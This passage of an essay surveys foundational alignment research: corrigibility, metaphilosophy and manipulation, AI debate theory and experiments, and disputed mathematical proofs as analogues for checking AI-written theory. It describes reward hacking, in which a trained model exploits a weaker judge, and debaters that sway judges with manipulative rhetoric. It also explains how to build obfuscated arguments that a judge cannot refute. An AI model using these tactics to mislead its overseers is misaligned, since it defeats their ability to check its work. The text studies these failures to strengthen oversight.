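| Correctability | What counts as shutting down, and how much useful work to give up for it | Designs that meet the conditions, and cases that break them |
| Decision theory | Whether to judge individual choices or designs for agents | Algorithms that do best by the chosen standard |
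| Eliciting latent knowledge | How unlikely a counterexample may be and still count | Training methods, and situations in which they fail |

People can't make all these decisions in advance, because research can reveal new conflicts between requirements. Researchers learned from a proof that some properties of good reasoning were incompatible, and they discovered the conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions for correctability by trying to satisfy both. If AI assistants found such conflicts, they would have to ask people which condition mattered more. This would use up some of the human time that is likely to be scarce during a takeoff.

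An imperfect criterion can still rule out bad proposals. The conditions for correctability were good enough to rule out utility indifference, and the builder-breaker game has ruled out many training methods. But people who leave the theory to AI eventually have to accept a proposal, and that requires much more confidence that their list of criteria is complete. Logical induction comes closest to providing a complete criterion, but even its market test captures only part of good reasoning.

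Human values and metaphilosophy are particularly hard to place in the table because people disagree about what would count as progress on them. Metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it good.

### Whether AI will be good at philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, considers metaphilosophy a serious gap. A good future may depend on right answers to philosophical questions about values, consciousness and how to make decisions. Humans seem to make some progress on such questions, but nobody can explain very well how, so it is hard to build that ability into an AI or check whether an AI has it. Dai worries that AI will speed up technology much more than philosophy. People would then have to make irreversible decisions sooner, with philosophical understanding that had barely improved.

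This worry applies even if the AI is honest. An AI that learned to imitate philosophers might reproduce their mistakes very quickly, and one that reasoned differently might reach conclusions humans couldn't evaluate. Understanding metaphilosophy first would help with both problems, but it might take longer than solving the original questions.

Carlsmith shares some of this concern in a later essay on what he calls "human-like philosophy", but he thinks people can postpone more of the work. He says philosophers often extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. They propose a general account of honesty or knowledge, test it against their intuitions about examples, and revise one or the other until the two fit. AIs will have to extend human concepts too, because they will encounter situations that nobody considered when training them.

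There may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral starting point through reflection. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with the same starting point could extend it in different ways, and may still care a great deal about which way they choose. An AI would therefore need to learn a human way of reflecting, much as someone absorbs a culture. People reflect differently, so someone has to decide whose way the AI should learn.

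He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy, but thinks it will be harder to make them disposed to do it when they could reason in some other way. Philosophy may also be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. People can practise judging forecasts on predictions that soon come true or fail, but they can't check an ethical theory that way.

Carlsmith still doesn't think humans have to solve these questions before building advanced AI, or even know what procedure would solve them. Many philosophical mistakes aren't catastrophic, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. People also don't need philosophy to recognise that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or escape from its developers. He would first build AIs that avoid such obvious misbehaviour, then use them to help create systems that people can trust with subtler questions.

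He also rejects the idea that a concept must remain reliable however hard an AI optimizes for it. An AI with a slightly strange idea of honesty may still be honest in every case that matters, especially if it treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour and isn't trying to be as honest as possible. The task is therefore much easier than finding a perfect definition.

Manipulation is the main exception. The AIs that help with later research will be able to influence the people they work for, so developers can't leave it to them to work out what manipulation is. A very capable assistant might know dozens of ways to present a result, each of which would lead readers to a different conclusion. Human ethics offers little guidance on which of these are explanation and which are manipulation, and people may not notice when the assistant gets one wrong.

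Formal work doesn't yet fill this gap. Soares and colleagues include a ban on manipulation in their general description of corrigibility, but their formal conditions cover only the shutdown button. They also warn against simply adding a penalty for deception, because an agent that still had a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

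Carlsmith's order of work is therefore more convincing for questions about the distant future than for the part of foundational theory that concerns correction. Humanity can wait to decide how to settle other planets, but the first AIs to work on this theory will need some acceptable understanding of manipulation when they begin. It needn't be a finished theory, though humans would have to be able to recognise serious failures without relying on the AI's own account of them.

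### Leaving instructions for later systems

Even if humans can't finish the theory in time, they may be able to develop it far enough for AI to use. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that an incomplete research agenda can guide what future AIs work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about which questions matter. He therefore thinks it can make sense to work on theory that would take humans alone decades to make useful, even if powerful AI is only a few years or months away. He considers this especially relevant to agent foundations and decision theory.

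The history of corrigibility provides some support. Soares and colleagues didn't solve the shutdown problem, but they listed conditions for a solution, and ten years later *Corrigibility Transformation* could measure its proposal against them. An AI could have used the same list, though this doesn't show that it would have used it well. The later researchers were human and could also question the conditions.

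One commenter thought that short timelines still reduced the value of such research, perhaps by a factor of ten. A half-finished paper on decision theory might be better than nothing, but the time spent on it could have gone to making existing models safer or to AI policy. The factor of ten is a guess, and the loss in value surely depends on what the theorist does. If AI will soon be able to write proofs easily, a month spent on a difficult proof may save very little, while discovering that two plausible conditions conflict could prevent the assistants from pursuing the wrong goal. Another commenter similarly concluded that the priorities should be ways to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all.

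The first commenter also feared that a mistaken agenda would entrench bad ideas. This is a real danger for the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigibility would "look nothing like" theirs, but much later work has kept the shutdown button. AI assistants could produce thousands of papers within the same framework before anyone questioned it. Theorists could reduce the risk by passing on their failed attempts and doubts along with their preferred definitions, and by asking some AIs to begin without the agenda.

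The same commenter suspected motivated reasoning, since people who enjoy long-term theory would like an argument for continuing it. Others objected that the plan assumes AI assistants that people can trust. Neither objection refutes Nesov's claim that some direction is better than none, but the second limits where it applies. An untrustworthy AI could interpret a vague agenda to suit itself, so the agenda would have to be precise enough for people to notice if it did.

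A more practical problem is that nobody may take up the work. According to one commenter, AI companies will decide what their automated researchers do, so those researchers probably won't work on an agenda that the companies' leaders don't respect. On this view, human theorists should spend more of their time establishing their credibility and explaining how their work would make AI safer.

Another commenter replied that researchers outside the companies can already use nearly the best models on their own projects, and that this can continue as long as one leading company keeps selling access. Critics expected companies to keep more computing power for themselves once AI could automate research. They thought companies might also withhold models that were useful for cyberattacks, or that could earn more if the company used them itself. If progress accelerated, outside researchers who were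 90 days behind could be using a model as far behind the best one as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

Foundational theory may need less computing power than experiments on large models, so outside researchers might be able to continue with modest resources. But they would still need a model capable of doing the theory. If the best models were available only inside a few companies, an agenda would have a better chance of being pursued with tests that the companies' own researchers could apply even if they didn't share the view of agency behind it.

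## Theorems and experiments on checking a stronger reasoner

People could agree on a test for a theory of agency and still be unable to tell whether a theory passes, because the argument that it does is too long or too difficult for them to check. Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this problem for decades, asking how much a checker with little computing power can learn from a far more powerful reasoner that may be lying.

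### Why checking can be easier than finding

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two large prime factors. No known method lets ordinary computers find the factors in a reasonable time, but anyone who had them could check them in an instant by multiplying them together.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether a statement has a proof of at most 10,000 lines in a formal language, because a computer can check such a proof line by line.

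This guarantees that evidence exists when the answer is yes, but not that anyone can find it. When the answer is no, there may be no short evidence to show the checker, since a failed search for a proof doesn't establish that there isn't one. Nobody has proved that some of these questions are much harder to answer than to check, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

A checker can do better by asking questions. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend tells you that one of two balls is red and the other is green. They look identical to you. You hide the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, your friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if your friend is right 20 times in a row, you can be almost certain that the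 balls differ, even though you can't see the difference.

This is an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that such proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with limited memory, even if it needs a very long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

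The theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, requires a checker that can toss coins the prover can't predict and that accepts a tiny chance of error. The prover needn't be honest, but an honest one may need enormous computing power to answer the checker's questions. The checker works by turning the problem into equations and testing them at random points, so the problem needs an exact formal statement, and a person can't use the method on an essay about the nature of goals.

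*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person questioning a single language model. The model's answers influence what the person asks next, so any limit on the chance of error has to hold whatever course the conversation takes.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the checker an ally instead of a set of equations. Two AIs compete to persuade a human judge:

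1. Both see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true things.
4. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could have reached the wrong answer if the debate had stopped earlier, so it should end only when neither AI expects to change the judge's mind by saying more. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

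A debate can be short even when the full argument is long. Suppose an AI presents an argument of 1,000 steps, of which step 620 is wrong, and its opponent knows this. The opponent asks what the AI claims to have established by step 500 and accepts the answer, so the flaw must come later. The opponent then disputes what the AI claims to have established by step 750, which puts the flaw between steps 501 and 750. After about ten halvings, only one step is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the judge has to check only that step.

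Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every question in PSPACE with a judge limited to quick computations, if the debaters can make more statements when the question is longer. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power this takes, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy to debates with human judges.

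A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), concerns human time, which was scarce in the earlier takeoff calculations. It reports that the judge needs to look at very few places in a debate. The number of places grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles the number.

A judge may still be unable to settle the last step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate in which the AIs narrow a proof thousands of pages long down to a single inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints", terms from category theory. A judge who has never studied that branch of mathematics would need another debate about what the words mean. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The theorem implies that debate can settle very hard questions if the judge is good enough, but it doesn't show that people are good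 enough judges.

### When nobody knows where the flaw is

The halving strategy works only if the opponent knows which half contains the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument.

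RSA-2048 gives a simple example. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A liar can still argue that it is by picking a suitable number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. An opponent who can't do this can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about an honest argument.

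Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were more worrying. Barnes and Christiano describe how to make one. You choose a related claim that would probably be true if your answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. You argue that this claim supports your answer, then repeat the process with other claims. If your answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims will include at least one false one 99.9% of the time. You don't know which claims are false, so your opponent may not be able to find them either.

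The judge can always check steps at random, but this rarely finds a single flaw in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is flawed, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it with 20 random checks and would need 500 checks for an even chance. Random checks work much better if an argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, the judge has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them with 20 checks.

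This considerably weakens the original theorem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited ability, people can essentially trust only what those debaters could have verified step by step with their own resources. An expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson can check, because the expert relies on concepts and instincts from experience. An AI with good judgement about definitions of agency might be in the same position.

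### Prover-estimator debate

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in a form people can judge. The side with the right answer can then win with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a fairly short computation by an AI may correspond to a human-readable argument too long for the AI to write down.

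In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the opponent's job instead. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly. Alice gains points if Bob's estimates are inconsistent in the direction she named, and later rounds are worth more points.

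Suppose again that one of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong and neither AI knows which. Bob says that the flaw is certainly there and is equally likely to be in either half, so he can reject the argument at once. Alice picks a half, then a quarter, and so on down to a single step, which Bob says has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The judge will almost certainly find that the step is right, but this shows only that Bob was off by 0.1 percentage points, which earns Alice very little. To do better, she would have to know something about where the flaw is that Bob doesn't, and Bob can prevent this by using somewhat more computing power than she does.

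Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from gaining much on average, even if her argument is obfuscated. An honest Alice can win too, but this requires more assumptions:

- The question has a yes-or-no answer, and whichever answer is right has a proof that people could check in principle, given enough time.
- Alice knows the right answer to every subquestion that might come up.
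- Her argument is stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make only a small difference to the conclusion.
- The human judgement at the end is correct.

Stability is the most restrictive of these. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works. If 99 of the 400 turned out to be wrong, most studies would still support the drug, so the argument is fairly stable. But one false step can ruin a mathematical proof. For a long proof in which every step is essential, the method guarantees little or no reduction in work compared with checking the whole proof. If the only available argument for a true answer is too unstable, Alice loses. This is a sensible way to fail when safety is at stake, but it means people would reject some correct theories.

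Asking Bob for probabilities also means that Alice has to break up her argument a few pieces at a time, because in the proof, each additional subclaim he considers at once multiplies the limit on his computing power by about eight. Developers would still need a training method that makes the AIs play the game well.

An earlier preprint of this theorem about how to check arguments contained an error in the main result, which came from the way it defined stability. Experts had to do further work to correct the definition, and the July 2026 version credits three coauthors with finding and fixing the error.

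### What happens when people and models judge debates

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge and asked it to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two AI debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, the first arguing for the right digit and the second for a wrong one. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the second debater had to commit to a digit in advance, and to 74.4% when it didn't. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, which made their task very different from an argument in words.

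Experiments with debate in natural language followed between 2022 and 2024, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their mixed results. Short debates at first failed to help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Later debates did help when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A judge of foundational theory would usually be in this last situation, able to read everything but unable to evaluate it.

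Carro and colleagues' own experiment is closer to this. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human judges first said which statement they believed, and about half started with a mistaken view of the general topic. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI that defended one statement, an arrangement called consultancy. The researchers also tried AI judges.

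| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |

The results for people are encouraging, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Their accuracy had also started below 50%, so part of the improvement could have come from abandoning a mistaken belief and guessing. Confident judges were right more often. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% chose the true statement, compared with 61.3% of all the judges in that analysis.

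Combining votes helped human judges more than discussion did, and talking further after a debate left their accuracy almost unchanged. Experiments with panels of seven AI judges showed why unrelated mistakes matter. The researchers told some judges to start from true beliefs about the topic and others from false ones. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members of a minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

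Debaters can also exploit human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

Other recent experiments concern what makes a critic useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming and logic problems, another criticised its answers but was free to agree with them, and a weaker AI acted as judge. The judge did significantly better than with consultancy for three of the five combinations of models, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers, and no better for the other two.

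In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. Almost all the benefit came from the first criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues say the result is still untested in areas where software can't check the answers.

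These experiments used debate to help a judge, but the original proposal was to use it to train AIs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic, played by the same model, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

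The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more for foundational theory. In mathematics, developers could look at the true answers and stop training before the model got worse, but they couldn't do that with definitions of agency. In early runs, however, the critic tried to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time until the researchers limited their length. The researchers could see the exploitation because they knew the right answers. The limits that worked went up to 150 words, which may be too short for a serious objection to a theory. Kenton and colleagues think that an AI trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some similar way.

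### Questions without a definite answer

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers could not have scored the judges without them. The theorems need definite answers because the halving strategy assumes that a wrong argument has at least one wrong part, and that the judge can eventually reach a part small enough to settle. Debate is useful because the judge's verdict on that part is evidence about the original question.

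Suppose an AI proposes a definition of agency, and its opponent objects that the definition would make a thermostat an agent. The judge can check the relevant clause to see whether it does. But if the AIs agree that it does and disagree about whether a thermostat *should* count, there may be no smaller fact to check. The judge has to decide, and training will reward the AI that better predicts the judge's decision. A debate about Newcomb's problem would similarly narrow down to whether to consider what an action is evidence for or only what it causes, and philosophers already disagree about that.

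Barnes and Christiano ran into a milder form of this problem. It can be unclear whether an ordinary sentence is true, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king, so they asked judges which of two answers was better. This lets people debate almost anything, but the outcome depends on the judge's standard of what is better. If that standard is wrong, perfect play will produce the answer that best meets it.

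As Bowkis and colleagues point out, existing methods of this kind assume that a person can judge each small question correctly. They also combine the answers using rules that are too simple to handle correlated evidence.

Debate can do more once people have set some conditions. If a proposed design and the possible situations are described exactly, it is a definite question whether the design gives an agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. AIs could then play the builder-breaker game with designs. In the theory of debate, this game has only two moves, and a design is right if it survives every possible reply. But a real opponent may miss a reply, such as the mechanical arm that defeated utility indifference, and the theorem's assumption of perfect play will then be false without anyone knowing it.

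Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check two things before relying on AI critics: that the critic is better than the judge, and that the judge verifies what the critic says. Developers could do this for shutdown designs with known flaws. For definitions, they would first need a set of right and wrong examples. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can judge and other people can't, using the experts' verdicts as the right answers. That might work for questions about whether a definition meets a stated condition, but the experts would have to agree with each other before it could work for questions about whether a definition captures what agency is.

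## Disputed proofs in the history of mathematics

Mathematicians agree more closely than most researchers about what counts as a right answer. Each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so a competent reader should in principle be able to check the whole argument. Yet experts have sometimes spent years unable to tell whether an argument was a proof, and have sometimes relied on one that wasn't. This happened despite a clear standard and honest authors, so it could also happen with a theory of agency written by AI.

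### A proof too long to referee

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Both the claim and the general strategy were easy to understand. Hales reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 cases, then used a computer to show that none of them was denser than Kepler's. This required solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. The written argument was about 250 pages long, and the programs and data took up about three gigabytes.

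The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, after four years of work they said they were "99% sure" that it was correct. They hadn't found a serious mistake, but they had run out of energy and didn't expect ever to be able to certify all of it. The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

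Being 99% sure of each result is a weak foundation for further work. If a theory rests on 50 results, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 60%.

Hales decided that a machine would have to do the checking. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the proof in a formal language so that software could verify every step. He expected it to take about twenty years of work. The project finished in August 2014, sixteen years after he and Ferguson had announced the proof. Hales and his colleagues also reorganised the argument and published corrections to the original, but the conclusion did not change.

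Length was almost the only obstacle to verifying this proof. Nobody disputed what a sphere was or what the theorem meant, so the doubts went away once a computer had enough time to check the argument.

### Errors that nobody was looking for

The referees of the Kepler proof knew they hadn't checked it completely. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described a more worrying case in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Much of his best-known research relied on a paper he had written in 1992–93, which several groups of mathematicians had studied in seminars and used in their own work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked each step. Voevodsky discovered only then that his proof of a key lemma was wrong, and that the lemma couldn't be saved as stated. A weaker lemma turned out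 to be enough for all the applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

A second error lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about a way of describing shapes algebraically. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem couldn't be true, but he couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so it wasn't obvious which of the two papers contained the mistake. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and had convinced each other that it didn't apply. Other mathematicians became wary of the theorem and didn't use it, but nobody publicly pressed them to defend it. Voevodsky went on believing it until the autumn of 2013.

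Vladimir Voevodsky thought errors in proofs went unnoticed because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. He spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants and on new foundations for mathematics suited to them.

His diagnosis is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on AI theorists. A language model learns from so many correct arguments that even its wrong ones are likely to resemble them. By the time people rely on it, the model may also have earned a reputation by solving problems they could check.

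Between about 1885 and 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their colleagues in the Italian school of algebraic geometry classified surfaces, relying heavily on geometric intuition. Later mathematicians found that much of the classification was right. But the Italian geometers lacked exact definitions for some of the objects they reasoned about, and some of their intuitions failed in cases that were hard to picture.

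In 1904, Enriques announced a geometric proof of a theorem about how curves can move within a surface. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem by other methods in 1910, but in 1921 Severi pointed out that Enriques's argument didn't work. Enriques was still trying to repair it late in his life. The kind of proof he wanted became possible only in the 1960s, when Alexander Grothendieck's new foundations gave an exact meaning to the infinitely small displacements that Enriques had used informally.

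Some of the claims were false. In 1946 Severi published an argument that a surface defined by an equation of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone, but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. David Mumford disproved another of Severi's claims, about collections of points on a surface, in 1968.

By the middle of the twentieth century, outsiders found it hard to know which of the Italian school of algebraic geometry's results to believe. Many of the arguments were too imprecise for anyone to say exactly what was missing, so more careful refereeing wouldn't have been enough. Oscar Zariski, André Weil and later Alexander Grothendieck had to rebuild the subject on algebraic definitions, which took about three decades.

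Of all these cases, this one most resembles foundational alignment theory, in which people also reason about things they can't yet define. Anyone who doubted the Italian geometers' general claims about surfaces could look for a surface that violated them. Alignment theorists can only sometimes look for counterexamples in this way. They found one such counterexample, an agent that builds a mechanical arm to press its own shutdown button, without having to build the agent.

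### An author who doubted his own proof

In December 2020 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who had won a Fields Medal two years earlier, asked people who worked with proof assistants to check a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved. Scholze thought it might be the most important theorem he had worked on. He had struggled with the proof for much of 2019 and still had some doubts about it, partly because he suspected nobody else had dared to go through the details.

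Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the project, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Within about six months, the team had verified the part that worried Scholze most. It finished verifying the whole theorem in July 2022, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), about nineteen months after he issued the challenge.

The theorem turned out to be right. The work also helped people understand it better, because the team found a simpler replacement for one part of the proof, and Scholze said he had learned what made the argument work. He had found it hard to keep all the interlocking parts in his head at once, but a computer can keep track of them easily.

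Scholze told the team which part he doubted and answered its questions, and he had good reason to want any mistake found. A trustworthy AI theorist should behave in roughly the same way. Scholze also took part in a much less satisfactory attempt to check a proof whose author had no such doubts.

### The abc conjecture

In the sum 5 + 27 = 32, the primes that divide the three numbers are 5, 3 and 2, and their product, 30, is less than 32. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reports that there are 3,044 sums *a + b = c* in which the numbers share no common factor and *a* and *b* are at most 100, and that the product of the primes is smaller than *c* in only seven of them. According to the abc conjecture, if you raise the product to any fixed power greater than 1, even 1.0001, there are only finitely many sums in which *c* is still larger.

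A proof of the abc conjecture would settle many other problems in number theory. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a highly respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers that he said contained one. They were more than 500 pages long and relied on about 500 pages of his earlier work. They also introduced a large new vocabulary for what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. According to Quanta Magazine, pages of definitions were followed by equally long theorems, whose proofs often consisted of little more than a statement that the result followed from the definitions.

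Most of the audience at a workshop in Oxford in late 2015 came away understanding the papers no better. When Brian Conrad of Stanford University published a report on the workshop, three mathematicians wrote to him within days to say that they had followed the papers as far as the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third one, and got stuck there. This was significant evidence that something was missing, because readers who were merely tired or confused would probably have given up in different places. But it didn't identify a definite error, and mathematicians were reluctant to say that a respected colleague was wrong without one. Scholze, one of the three, waited until December 2017 to say publicly that he couldn't follow the proof. By then there was a rumour that a journal had accepted the papers.

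In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Stix is an expert in Mochizuki's area of research. Scholze and Stix concluded in their July 2018 report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, that "there is no proof" and that small changes wouldn't rescue the strategy.

Corollary 3.12 of IUT compares two volumes measured in different copies of the real numbers. The comparison is meaningful only if you know how the units in the two copies are related. According to Stix, the units agree between neighbouring copies, but going all the way round a circle of copies gives different results depending on the direction.

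A simplified version of the algebra shows why this matters. Let *H* be the quantity that Mochizuki needs to bound, *D* the quantity that is supposed to bound it, and *ℓ* a large prime number. Leaving out some small corrections, Scholze and Stix describe the inequality he needs as

*−H/2ℓ ≤ the average of (jD − j²H/2ℓ)*

where *j* takes every whole number from 1 to (*ℓ* − 1)/2. If *ℓ* is 101, the average of *j* is 25.5 and the average of *j²* is 858.5. There is then far more *H* on the right than on the left, and rearranging gives *H* ≤ 6.007*D*, which is the kind of bound that would prove the conjecture.

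Scholze and Stix argue that the factor *j²* disappears if you make the measuring sticks agree. Both sides then contain the same amount of *H*, which cancels and leaves 0 ≤ 25.5*D*. This inequality is true but does not constrain *H*.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as identical when his theory needs to keep them distinct. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), he complained that they expressed vague doubts without rigorous proofs. *ABC is Still a Conjecture* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that the only justification he and his colleagues could find for the simplification was of the form "I don't see why not".

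Scholze and Stix admitted that they had radically simplified the theory, but said that in a week of discussion Mochizuki hadn't been able to convince them that their simplifications weren't allowed. The two sides therefore disagreed largely about who had the burden of proof. In mathematics, an author normally has to convince the experts, and by that rule Scholze and Stix had the better case, even if they hadn't refuted every possible version of the argument.

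Peer review didn't settle the matter. Mochizuki was editor-in-chief of the journal, *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) reported that the journal had decided to publish the papers, and that the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision. The papers appeared in March 2021, according to *Guides on the IUT theory of Shinichi Mochizuki*, a list on the website of Ivan Fesenko, one of the theory's supporters. Conrad had expected the referees to insist on a much clearer proof of Corollary 3.12. At the time of the 2017 rumour, according to Inference (2019), Mochizuki's log of changes recorded little more for that proof than a misprint corrected by deleting a parenthesis.

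Publication changed few minds. In 2018 Fesenko had counted 12 to 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it, but Conrad said that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still considers the conjecture open and the theory faulty, and that hardly any experts are willing to discuss it.

In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki's theory has a gap, that Scholze and Stix were wrong to think it couldn't be filled, and that his own work fills it. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and that the experts Woit has asked are pessimistic.

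Disputes like this are rare. One mathematician commenting on Woit's post had found perhaps eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. The authors typically resisted for a couple of days, agreed there was a gap, spent a couple of months trying to repair it, and then withdrew the claim. Mathematicians are evidently quite good at correcting one another when the author and the critic can agree on where the problem is.

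### Putting the disputed step into Lean

The success of the Liquid Tensor Experiment led Fumiharu Kato, who directs the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan, to try the same approach on IUT. His LANA Project began full-scale work in September 2024, though he didn't announce it until 31 March 2026. Its five core members include Commelin, Topaz, and Hoshi, whose role was to explain the theory. Commelin had previously said that people should use the proof assistant Lean to check IUT only if experts in the theory took part.

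Kato explained that the team had to understand the papers before it could translate them into code. Its members spent more than a year in intensive discussions, with meetings in four countries. They kept returning to how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the result just before it. Topaz said they could now state this point precisely enough to formalise it but couldn't get beyond it. Hoshi regretted that many of his colleagues still felt there was an insurmountable wall there.

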